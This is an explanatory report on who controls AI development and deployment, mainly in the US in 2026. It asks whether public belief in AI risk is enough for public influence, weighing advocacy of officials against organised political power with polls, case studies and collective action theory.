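# Public control over AI development and deployment, and whether correct beliefs about risk are enough to gain it

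## What control over AI consists of, and who has it now

Public control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of the people AI affects to decide, or help decide, what companies and governments build, release and use. In polls in several countries, most people say AI is moving too fast and want it slowed. It has not slowed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

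People disagree about why the public's wish for control over AI has had so little effect. The public may not understand the danger well enough to insist on control, or it may understand the danger but have no means of acting on it. To judge between these explanations, we need to know something about which decisions are at stake and who makes them. The most common phrase for the subject, "democratising AI", tends to obscure both.

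### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues) found that AI companies and their critics use the phrase in its title for four different aims, so they often talk past one another.

Democratising the *use* of AI means making it cheap and easy for many people to use. Microsoft meant this when it spoke of taking AI out of the ivory tower and putting it into every application. Democratising *development* means letting more people help to build AI, for instance by publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or by sharing computing power. More than 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM this way over a year, with coordination from the start-up Hugging Face and money from the French government. Democratising *profits* means sharing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give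 away part of its profits once they passed a very high mark, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be developed, used and shared.

Only governance concerns who makes the decisions. A person could have a free chatbot, a downloadable model and a yearly cheque from an AI company, and still have no say in whether that company trains something more dangerous next year. Seger and colleagues add that wider access has no value in itself. It is good if the people it affects want it, and sometimes they will not. For example, a drug-discovery tool is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but anyone with access might use it to design toxins. A public with real authority over such a tool could reasonably vote to restrict it, as countries already restrict some medicines and, by treaty, nuclear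 weapons. Democratic governance would then reduce access, the opposite of what the companies' slogan suggests.

Some kinds of access limit later governance because they cannot be undone. Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and to others case by case. A week later, the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network. After that, neither Meta nor any government could control who used the model, however good their procedures for deciding were.

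### Power, influence and binding decision rights

The standard starting point is the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. Applied to AI, power is the capacity to make, block or reverse a decision against resistance. Influence is the weaker ability to make a decision more or less likely without being able to settle it. A binding decision right is a legal or contractual power to make, block or reverse a decision, and a chance to comment is not enough. For example, a county board member who votes down a building permit is using such a right, while a resident who spoke against the permit before the vote had influence at most.

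Choosing between products is an even weaker form of control. In the opinion piece *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) observes that people can choose freely among the options on a screen and still have almost no say in who decides what those options are. Customers who switch chatbots may change what companies sell, but switching gives them no say in whether anyone should build the next model.

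Formal rights over AI do not always match actual power. An official may get a company to hold back a model with a phone call, without any statute, while an official who has statutory authority may not know what the company is doing. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, where "epistemic" refers to control over knowledge. A binding decision right is a form of authoritative power, whereas the leading companies' strength is in money and knowledge. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of the largest systems. A regulator with full authority to stop a model would still depend on its developer for information about it.

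### Five decisions, and who makes them

Five decisions shape an AI system's development and deployment. In the United States, where the leading companies in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are based, control over them is divided roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it now | Who can lawfully overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| What to research | Company leaders and their research staff | No official in general; Congress could legislate, within free-speech limits |
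| Whether to train a model | Company leaders | No official in general; Congress could legislate |
| Whether to release it | Company leaders, since June 2026 under pressure from the White House | The Commerce Department through export controls, on disputed authority; the courts |
| On what terms to deploy it | The developer, then the employer, school or agency that adopts it | Legislatures, regulators and courts, each in its own field |
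| Where to build data centres | The developer or its landlord, with local permission | Local and state governments; courts; voters, where the law allows a referendum |

**Research and training.** Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI, which supplies this list to Stanford HAI, picks the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the figures cover the models that researchers notice, not all AI work. That is the right group to count here. A few firms' plans heavily influence what the field builds next, and those plans depend on how founders, directors and investors have divided authority within each firm.

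No US official has a general power to forbid a line of AI research or a training run. Congress could create one, but a law that classified research as secret would face courts hostile to "prior restraint", meaning government bans on speech before publication. California has gone furthest with disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but developers in the state still don't need permission to start training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how to implement the act, which California was still deciding a year after it passed.

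The strongest means of control at this stage is restricting access to hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and a government that controls exports of chips or chip-making equipment can deprive a foreign developer of computing power. Officials in a few countries therefore have some control over training abroad, though this gives residents of those countries no direct control. Rules for AI products mostly apply later. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, drawing on a mapping project at MIT, report that regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring, after developers have made the design choices that are hardest to reverse.

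Until the summer of 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. Anthropic picked the organisations that could use Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. One clause stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

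Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so the order kept two of the most capable models in the world off the market for everyone for eighteen days. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

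It is unclear whether the department had the right to do so. It cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing export regulation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein thought the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed more doubt, partly because the department's own export office had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The head of that office told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

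The government then seems to have relied more on pressure than on law. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said openly that the government had asked it to. It released the model more widely after the administration reportedly approved this in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing, with the treatment of Anthropic as the implicit threat. In a CNBC report that survives in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves releases, while two other people said the administration had begun to dictate which companies got early access. OpenAI's own statement confirms that the government asked and the company complied. The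 think tank infers that OpenAI complied out of fear, which is reasonable, but the think tank is hostile to this administration.

Analysts at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully require permits under a formal licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the gap that a voluntary scheme leaves if a major developer declines to take part. Outsiders also cannot check how the scheme works. The administration finished its framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, or by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) returned to the subject. The US government therefore gained a good deal of control over AI in 2026 without the public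 gaining much. The executive has shown that it can stop a release within hours, but the public cannot read the terms on which it might do so again.

Some other governments have clearer powers at this stage. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. In China, companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state.

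**Terms of deployment.** How a developer releases a model determines how much control it keeps. In 2025, the most common route was an API, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. An API lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, so the company can later change the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. The next most common route was to publish the weights without restrictions, and a developer that does this gives up those powers on release.

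After a developer builds an AI system, a hospital, school board or welfare office decides whether to use it. Legislatures can ban particular uses, and courts can award damages. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that most schemes for governing AI cover how a system should behave and whom to blame when it fails, but, outside a few narrow bans in European law, not whether AI should be used in a field such as child protection at all. Experts and interest groups settle the rest among themselves. The order of these decisions matters because withdrawing a system later may not restore what was there before. After officials in Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social work there remained automated and less skilled than it had been. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the public to have a say in where AI is used, early enough to affect the decision,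 but not to direct every technical choice, which would be unworkable. Daly suggests a modest version for public bodies. Before signing an AI contract, they would publish in plain language what data the system needs and who can suspend it, and give the people affected time to object.

**Data centres.** The United States had 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. A company picks the site, but it usually needs land-use permission from a town or county and electricity from a utility that state regulators oversee. Residents can speak at hearings, vote out officials who ignore them and, in some places, force a referendum, though a state legislature can take the decision away from local government. Ordinary people have the most formal say at this stage, but it is also the furthest from the questions that worry people about frontier AI. If a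 county refuses a data centre, the company may build in the next county and train the same model there.

### From belief to effect

For correct beliefs about the risks of AI to change what happens, five conditions must be met. Most people must hold the *beliefs*. The issue must have *salience*, meaning that people give it weight without a pollster's prompting, above all when they vote. There must be *organised demand* from groups that ask for something specific and can reward or punish the people who decide. Someone answerable to that demand must have a *binding decision right*. And there must be *enforcement*, so that the decision changes conduct.

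The history of smoking in the United States has a failure at every one of these steps.

Researchers had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by the early 1950s. The tobacco companies spent the following decades casting doubt on the link, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had committed fraud. Doubt became much harder to sustain after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but smoking seldom decided how people voted. Congress responded in 1965 with a mildly worded warning label and barred the states from requiring stronger ones. Tobacco growers and manufacturers were also better organised than their opponents. They had lobbyists and friendly committee chairmen, while people who disliked breathing others' smoke had little representation until non-smokers' groups formed in the 1970s and began to press town councils and state legislatures.

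By the 1990s all three of those conditions were much closer to being met, but later steps toward control failed. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority. The agency was right about the danger and had broad support, but it lacked the right to make binding decisions until Congress granted it in 2009. Enforcement was also a problem. States had long banned sales to children, but shopkeepers kept selling to them until Congress threatened in 1992 to cut the federal grants of states that did not enforce their own laws.

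The five steps do not have to come in this order. Non-smokers' groups drew on public concern about smoking but also increased it, and some towns restricted smoking long before most voters cared about the issue. Governments can also act without waiting for public demand, as the Commerce Department did when it took two AI models off the market in June 2026. The steps describe only how a public's beliefs come to have an effect.

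### The question

Are correct beliefs about the risks of AI sufficient for public influence over it, merely necessary, or neither?

If correct beliefs about risk are enough to gain public control over AI, then once most people hold them, voters will start to care, groups will form, and legislators will find or create the powers they need. This claim is meaningful only with a time limit. The FDA gained authority over tobacco forty-five years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. If the public took that long to gain influence over frontier AI, it would probably be too late to affect the decisions it cared about.

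If correct beliefs about risk are necessary but not sufficient, the public cannot gain influence over AI without them, but a well-informed public can still fail because it is not organised or because no one has the authority to act.

Correct beliefs about risk may be neither necessary nor sufficient for public control over AI. Residents might block a data centre because of their electricity bills, with no view about frontier AI or a mistaken one, while a public that understood the risks precisely might gain no influence. In that case, correct beliefs may still affect what people ask for, and so whether their influence does any good, but not whether they have influence.

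The public influences a decision about AI only if it leads whoever has the power to decide to do something they would not have done otherwise. If most people want a model delayed and its developer delays it for its own commercial reasons, the public gets what it wanted but has not influenced the decision. Working out who controls AI in this sense does not require settling how dangerous AI is.

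## The view that the missing piece is understanding of the risk

One explanation for governments' failure to restrain AI is that the people running them do not understand how dangerous it could become. The fullest case for this is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay for people who work on AI safety. Segerie heads CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risks, so he is recommending the kind of work his own organisation does. He tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

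Segerie starts from measures that experts already know would help but that few companies or governments have adopted. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen every order for dangerous viruses. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned the idea, but screening was still not compulsory when he wrote. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, had given no company more than 35 per cent, though a company that matched the best existing practice in the industry would score 59 per cent. Segerie concludes that more research would mostly add to the list of measures that are not being carried out. He thinks the missing piece is political will, which is lacking because officials do not believe in the danger.

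### Two funnels

Segerie describes an official's progress as a series of levels. At Level 0, the official knows that serious people think AI poses a big problem. At Level 1, the official believes that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. At Level 2, the official pushes for measures against it, and at Level 3 keeps pushing even when doing so hurts or isolates them. Segerie roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0.

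He calls this the belief funnel. A separate "public incentive funnel" works through voters, who can make it politically damaging for politicians to do nothing. Segerie thinks both matter, but that work on the belief funnel has barely started, and it involves far fewer people. He estimates that about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy and that another 1,000 or so surround them, including ministers' advisers, legislative staff and leading journalists. Lobbying only a president would not work, because a president's views are roughly the average of their advisers' views, and officials who see no point in a law will not enforce it. Segerie guesses that most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

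This is more plausible than the claim that an informed public will get its way. The public's beliefs normally reach someone with the power to make binding decisions only when the issue is salient and people organise to demand action, but an official who already has that power can act without either. If the US commerce secretary came to believe that a model might escape its developer's control, the department could try to use the export powers it used against Anthropic in June 2026, even without public pressure.

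The public would not have gained any control, however. The secretary would be acting on a private conviction, and a successor with different convictions could reverse the decision. Segerie aims to lower the risk of catastrophe, and the belief funnel might do that without giving the public any more power.

One reader of the essay objected that the two funnels are not separate, since elected officials need votes and staff answer to those officials. Segerie replied that the connection is too loose and slow to matter in the time available. Most Americans had favoured regulating AI for a while, but Washington had largely not acted. In France, CeSIA helped bring about a video on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that drew 5 million views, but its concrete policy successes came from face-to-face meetings. So even the leading advocate of this view does not think correct beliefs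 among the public are enough, though he thinks correct beliefs among officials might be.

### What political will would be worth

Segerie illustrates the stakes with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who assessed the chance that AI systems take over from people. Greenblatt put the risk at about 45 per cent under "Plan D", which is roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7 per cent under "Plan A", in which governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow development down. On those figures, political will would remove 84 per cent of the risk.

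Greenblatt then commented on the essay, saying that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction and that it would depend a lot on how well governments carried out the plan. Segerie added the newer estimate for Plan A, about 19 per cent, which lowers the reduction to 58 per cent.

These numbers are one well-informed person's judgement, and they are rough, since a revision nearly triples the remaining risk under Plan A. They still imply that an agreement would be extremely valuable. But they don't help explain how to reach one, because Plan A assumes that governments already want it.

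### What officials and organisations say

By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They were split almost evenly between the parties. Segerie counts only about three members at Level 3. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to have their strongest models tested for loss of control before release, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill of his own.

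Segerie cites the 40 members of Congress who had raised the subject as a sign that national legislatures are a bit further along than international forums. They are only 7 per cent of Congress, but their number had doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023. At that rate, more than half of Congress would have raised the subject by the end of 2027. The rate will probably fall, since the members who were easiest to interest presumably came first. Even so, ignorance in Congress seems to be declining.

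His other count comes from the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, which received 1,534 written submissions. CeSIA searched them for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

The last figure, one submission in 1,534, correctly counts uses of the word but greatly understates how many submissions raised the subject. A reader had an AI model check each submission for its meaning, and it flagged 108 of them, or 7 per cent, as raising loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow. He then went back to 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had tagged as concerning AI that pursues its own goals, and found about nine that discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Explicit discussion of existential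 risk therefore still appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of submissions.

The submissions also probably do not show what their writers believe. Segerie himself reports that organisations often worry about extinction in private and leave it out of public documents. Around ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to one consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA refused to sign it, but had taken the risk page off its own website to look more respectable. If this is common, many people who understand the danger are keeping quiet about it, and explaining it to them again would not help.

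### What the public already believes

American polls from late 2026 fit poorly with Segerie's description of the public as "apathetic". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control and few trusted either party to manage it.

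Answers like these depend on how the question is asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though many people choose a neutral answer when they can, as 37 per cent did in a Pew survey. People can also be concerned about AI without understanding the risk. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A specialist in AI takeover might say that most of the public is worried about the wrong thing.

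Segerie's claim that people seldom raise AI unprompted is better supported, although his evidence is dated. He cites Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, in which about 1 per cent of respondents named AI. He also notes that AI was missing from Pew's ranking of 24 national problems in February 2025, but Pew chose the problems on that list, so AI's absence shows little about what the public had in mind. In June 2026, GZERO Media reported on a poll across richer and poorer countries in which AI ranked above immigration and energy security as a concern.

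The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey does not support the claim that the public has grown less afraid of losing control of AI, though some campaigners believe it has. They cite the foundation as the source for a fall in concern from 67 to 36 per cent over two years. Seismic, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, so the survey could have supplied only the later figure. The findings announced in Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) do not include the fall, and the report presents concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream.

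The claim that concern halved is also incompatible with work by Seismic's own staff. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) puts concern about loss of control at a steady 60 per cent or so across various polls. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism, 67 per cent of Americans said AI would have consequences beyond our control. Without a comparable earlier survey to support it, the claim should carry no weight.

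### Why warnings of extinction lead to little action

If most people already say they are worried, the question is why so few act. Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers.

The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. People may therefore notice a warning that AI will kill everyone but not respond to it.

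The next barrier is exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, which few people would guess without doing the sum. Warnings about AI often depend on this kind of growth, since they describe AI systems speeding up the development of better ones. The predicted dates seem absurd to anyone who imagines steady growth instead.

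Finally, people remember and respond to information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most people have worried about losing a job or about a child in trouble, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most of the available images of one come from films.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. Mortality avoidance looks the weakest of the three. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people consider preventing extinction a priority that deserves far more resources. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed Americans their own deaths in a nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success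 in changing opinion. They say it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than fear of death.

Their message test gives more direct evidence. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Respondents only compared messages with one another, so the test ranks the messages but doesn't show whether any of them would get people to act.

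An experiment in Britain had partly different results. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, had about 3,500 people read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to a policy advocate who summarised the results in a comment on Segerie's essay, extinction was again the least effective at motivating people, but job loss was also among the least effective, even though it was the harm people mentioned first. The reason may be one found in the American focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw job loss as a political matter.

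In the British trial, anger predicted action but anxiety did not. Reading about AI in warfare also raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Both experiments suggest that a campaign could teach people about takeover without moving them to act, whereas a campaign about a more immediate issue might mobilise people who never think about takeover.

### Whether belief leads officials to act

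For the belief funnel to work, conversations have to change what officials believe, and their new beliefs have to change what they do.

Segerie cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on "deep canvassing", in which canvassers talk with people on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and encourage them to discuss their own experiences. The conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Segerie infers that one meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that officials must hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

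Repetition may not be enough either. Four effects of that size, even if they added up fully, would move the same person only to about the 63rd percentile. The comparison is loose, though, because Broockman and Kalla's canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, on which people often have settled feelings. An official who has never thought about AI takeover may change their views much more in one meeting.

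Segerie has little evidence that belief then leads to action, and his levels make this gap easy to miss. Levels 0 and 1 describe what an official believes and Levels 2 and 3 describe what the official does, so he assumes that officials move from belief to action. He counts few officials who talk about takeover and very few who act against it. We would expect those counts if belief caused action, but also if officials learned about a danger and acted on it only when voters or donors pressed them to, or only after a frightening event.

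Some cases support Segerie. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. He also credits California's SB 53 to one legislator, Scott Wiener, who cared a lot about the subject. These cases are better evidence than any count of words, because someone became convinced and acted. But an advocate picked these successes, and there is no tally of the legislators who were convinced and did nothing. The cases also produced only hearings and a disclosure law, which fall well short of the power to stop a training run.

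A survey of US national-security leaders suggests otherwise. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they thought the country should reconsider its push for leadership in AI. One nonetheless expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. Perhaps few of them had the authority to change course. If so, they lacked power or agreement with others, and further briefings on the risk would not provide either. Several heads of AI companies, who do have authority, have also warned that AI could cause extinction but have continued to build it.

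Belief in the danger can even speed up development. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of extinction by AI to a wide readership, and it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Segerie, adapting an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, answers that awareness does harm when advocates have nothing specific to ask for, and that they now have plenty to ask for. That is a sensible amendment, but it means that belief is useful only when combined with, at least, specific requests.

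Officials may also learn faster from events than from advocates. Segerie concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risk than all civil-society groups combined. He still thinks waiting for a disaster is a mistake. Following the campaigner Holly Elmore, he argues that an event changes minds only if people already believe such an event would mean danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. After Mythos, officials he met asked whether it was just hype, and those who took it seriously worried only about hacking.

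Elmore's conditions are plausible, but they make the view hard to test. If an event moves officials, advocates can credit their own earlier work, and if it doesn't, they can say that more of that work was needed. A better test would be to brief randomly chosen legislators several times and then compare their bills and votes with those of other legislators. Segerie cites no such study, and admits that the effects of advocacy are mostly impossible to trace.

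### Pressure without understanding

People who hold this view can accept much of this and still reply that pressure without understanding produces the wrong laws. Segerie points to a recent G7 meeting where child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda and loss of control was left out of the ministers' declaration. He adds that if officials adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

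The commentator Anton Leicht makes a related argument against building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that such a movement would probably eventually abandon extinction risk as an issue. The demands that draw crowds, such as halting data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and a badly run campaign could damage the credibility of AI safety experts.

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 lends the reply some support. It was the most forceful action any US official had taken on a frontier model, and it restricted access by nationality. Such a rule might keep a hacking tool from a foreign spy, but it does nothing about a model that its own developer cannot control.

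Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful about laws that start from everyday harms. Parents angry about chatbots and teenage suicide might win mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, and regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were also separate causes before they grew into a single environmental agenda. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such a campaign could stop at parental controls and warning labels, which would calm the public without giving regulators new powers over frontier AI.

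The reply is persuasive about the quality of laws, but it doesn't show that the public needs understanding to have influence. If pressure without understanding produces bad laws, it still produces laws, so a lack of understanding was not what kept the public from having influence. Even for a good law, only the people who draft it need to understand AI takeover, along with enough of its sponsors to defend it when companies ask for exemptions. Segerie's 1,000 people are a reasonable guess at that group, but they would be writing the details of a law that somebody else had forced onto the agenda. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that turn up organised will shape what it passes.

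## The view that the missing piece is organised power

Many campaigners think the public already knows enough about AI to want control over it, but isn't organised enough to gain that control. AI companies can reward and punish politicians while most people cannot, and telling more people about the danger does not change that.

Kornbluh (2026), a former principal deputy chief technology officer of the United States, makes a version of this argument in *Democracy should have the keys*. Kornbluh thinks people talk too much about how powerful the models are and too little about who holds power in an AI economy and whom they answer to. A few companies control the chips, cloud services, models and apps, and their incentives differ from the public's. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses the name "AI Populists" for campaigners who believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology.

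Gun laws are a discouraging precedent. Gioino (2026) points out in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that Congress rarely acts on them, even though most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for decades and measures such as background checks have close to 90 per cent support in both parties.

An advocate who lobbied Congress for AI safety laws argued that the expected value of work on AI governance is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, even an excellent bill achieves almost nothing. The formula also implies that effort should go to whichever factor is smaller. If Q is 8 and P is 2, another unit of P raises the product from 16 to 24, while another unit of Q raises it only to 18.

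The same advocate estimated how much attention a proposal gets if nobody promotes it. A congressional staff member might work 3,000 hours a year across six policy areas. With 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic, that leaves one hour a year for each proposal.

Taken literally, though, the formula gives ideas as much weight as power. Q can be zero too, and if the idea is harmful, Q is negative and more power makes things worse.

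### What the campaign groups want

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former software engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse of their systems. He then ran for Congress, and Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI investors and OpenAI's president, spent millions against him. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.) In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) argued that the spending was meant to warn other politicians. If it could destroy one candidate, legislators everywhere would avoid the subject, and he said Democratic leaders had already told candidates in close races to avoid it.

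Bores lost his primary, and in September 2026 he started a non-profit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. According to Gioino, it will work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there. Bores wants them to develop their own agendas on AI and agree on a minimum that they all support.

Tomorrow Together wants the Democratic Party to take up AI as an issue. One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, was deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race* quotes an essay in which he wrote about people being told they have no agency over a force that will reshape their job prospects. The group backed candidates in the midterms and then announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic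 political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that wants to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. Tech employees, unions and parents supplied its first $5 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Co-founder Shaunna Thomas said the group was not trying to match the industry's spending. In *Who we are*, the group says the question is whether the people AI affects "will have any say" in how it changes the world.

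Unions have joined broader coalitions as well. More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions. Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders have also endorsed it.

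The RAISE Act is the best evidence these groups have. Bores says that passing it took a coalition of 55 organisations, and that the opponents were always the same small part of Silicon Valley. But the act also had a sponsor with a computer science degree who understood the subject and cared about it, and Segerie credits California's very similar law to one committed legislator. It is therefore unclear from these laws whether a coalition or a committed legislator could succeed alone. Both laws also require disclosure, which companies presumably resist less than they would resist a power to stop training.

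### Why small groups out-organise large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a large group often fails to act on a shared interest, a difficulty known as a collective action problem. If a campaign wins a stricter AI law, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and if most people do that, there is no campaign. Small groups suffer from this less, because one member may gain enough to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile.

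Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI firms $1 billion each and be worth $100 each to 100 million people. In total, the public has $10 billion at stake and the firms have $5 billion. Either side can run a $50 million campaign that raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and a smaller campaign has a proportionally smaller effect.

| | Five firms | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
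| Stake per member | $1 billion | $100 |
| Total stake | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Equal share of the campaign's cost | $10 million | $0.50 |
| Gain to each member if all contribute | $100 million | $10 |
| Gain to one member from its own share alone | $20 million | $0.0000001 |

The campaign costs the public 50 cents a head and is worth $10 a head, but nobody can decide on behalf of 100 million people to run it. One person's 50 cents improves the odds by one in a billion, which is worth a hundred-thousandth of a cent to them. A firm that pays its $10 million share gets $20 million in return. It would pay the full $50 million alone, because improving the odds by 10 points is worth $100 million to it.

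Convincing people that AI is dangerous does little to change this. Suppose they all become certain that AI will kill them without the rule, and each values their own life at $10 million. The 50 cents would then buy only one cent's worth of safety, so a purely self-interested person would still keep the money.

This result assumes that people are self-interested. Someone who also counted everyone else's gains would see that the original 50 cents buys $10 of public benefit, and would pay. People do vote, march and donate for reasons like this, so Olson's argument shows that large groups find it harder to organise, not that they never do.

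Olson also described how some large groups overcome this problem by offering "selective incentives", benefits that only members get. The National Rifle Association gives its members magazines, training and discounts, and has used the resulting membership to defeat measures that far more people support. Unions bargain over pay and defend members in disputes with employers. An organisation that people joined for such reasons can campaign on AI without first persuading each member that a contribution would make a difference, so it makes sense for Who Decides to work through existing organisations and for Guardrails Alliance to seek support from teachers' unions.

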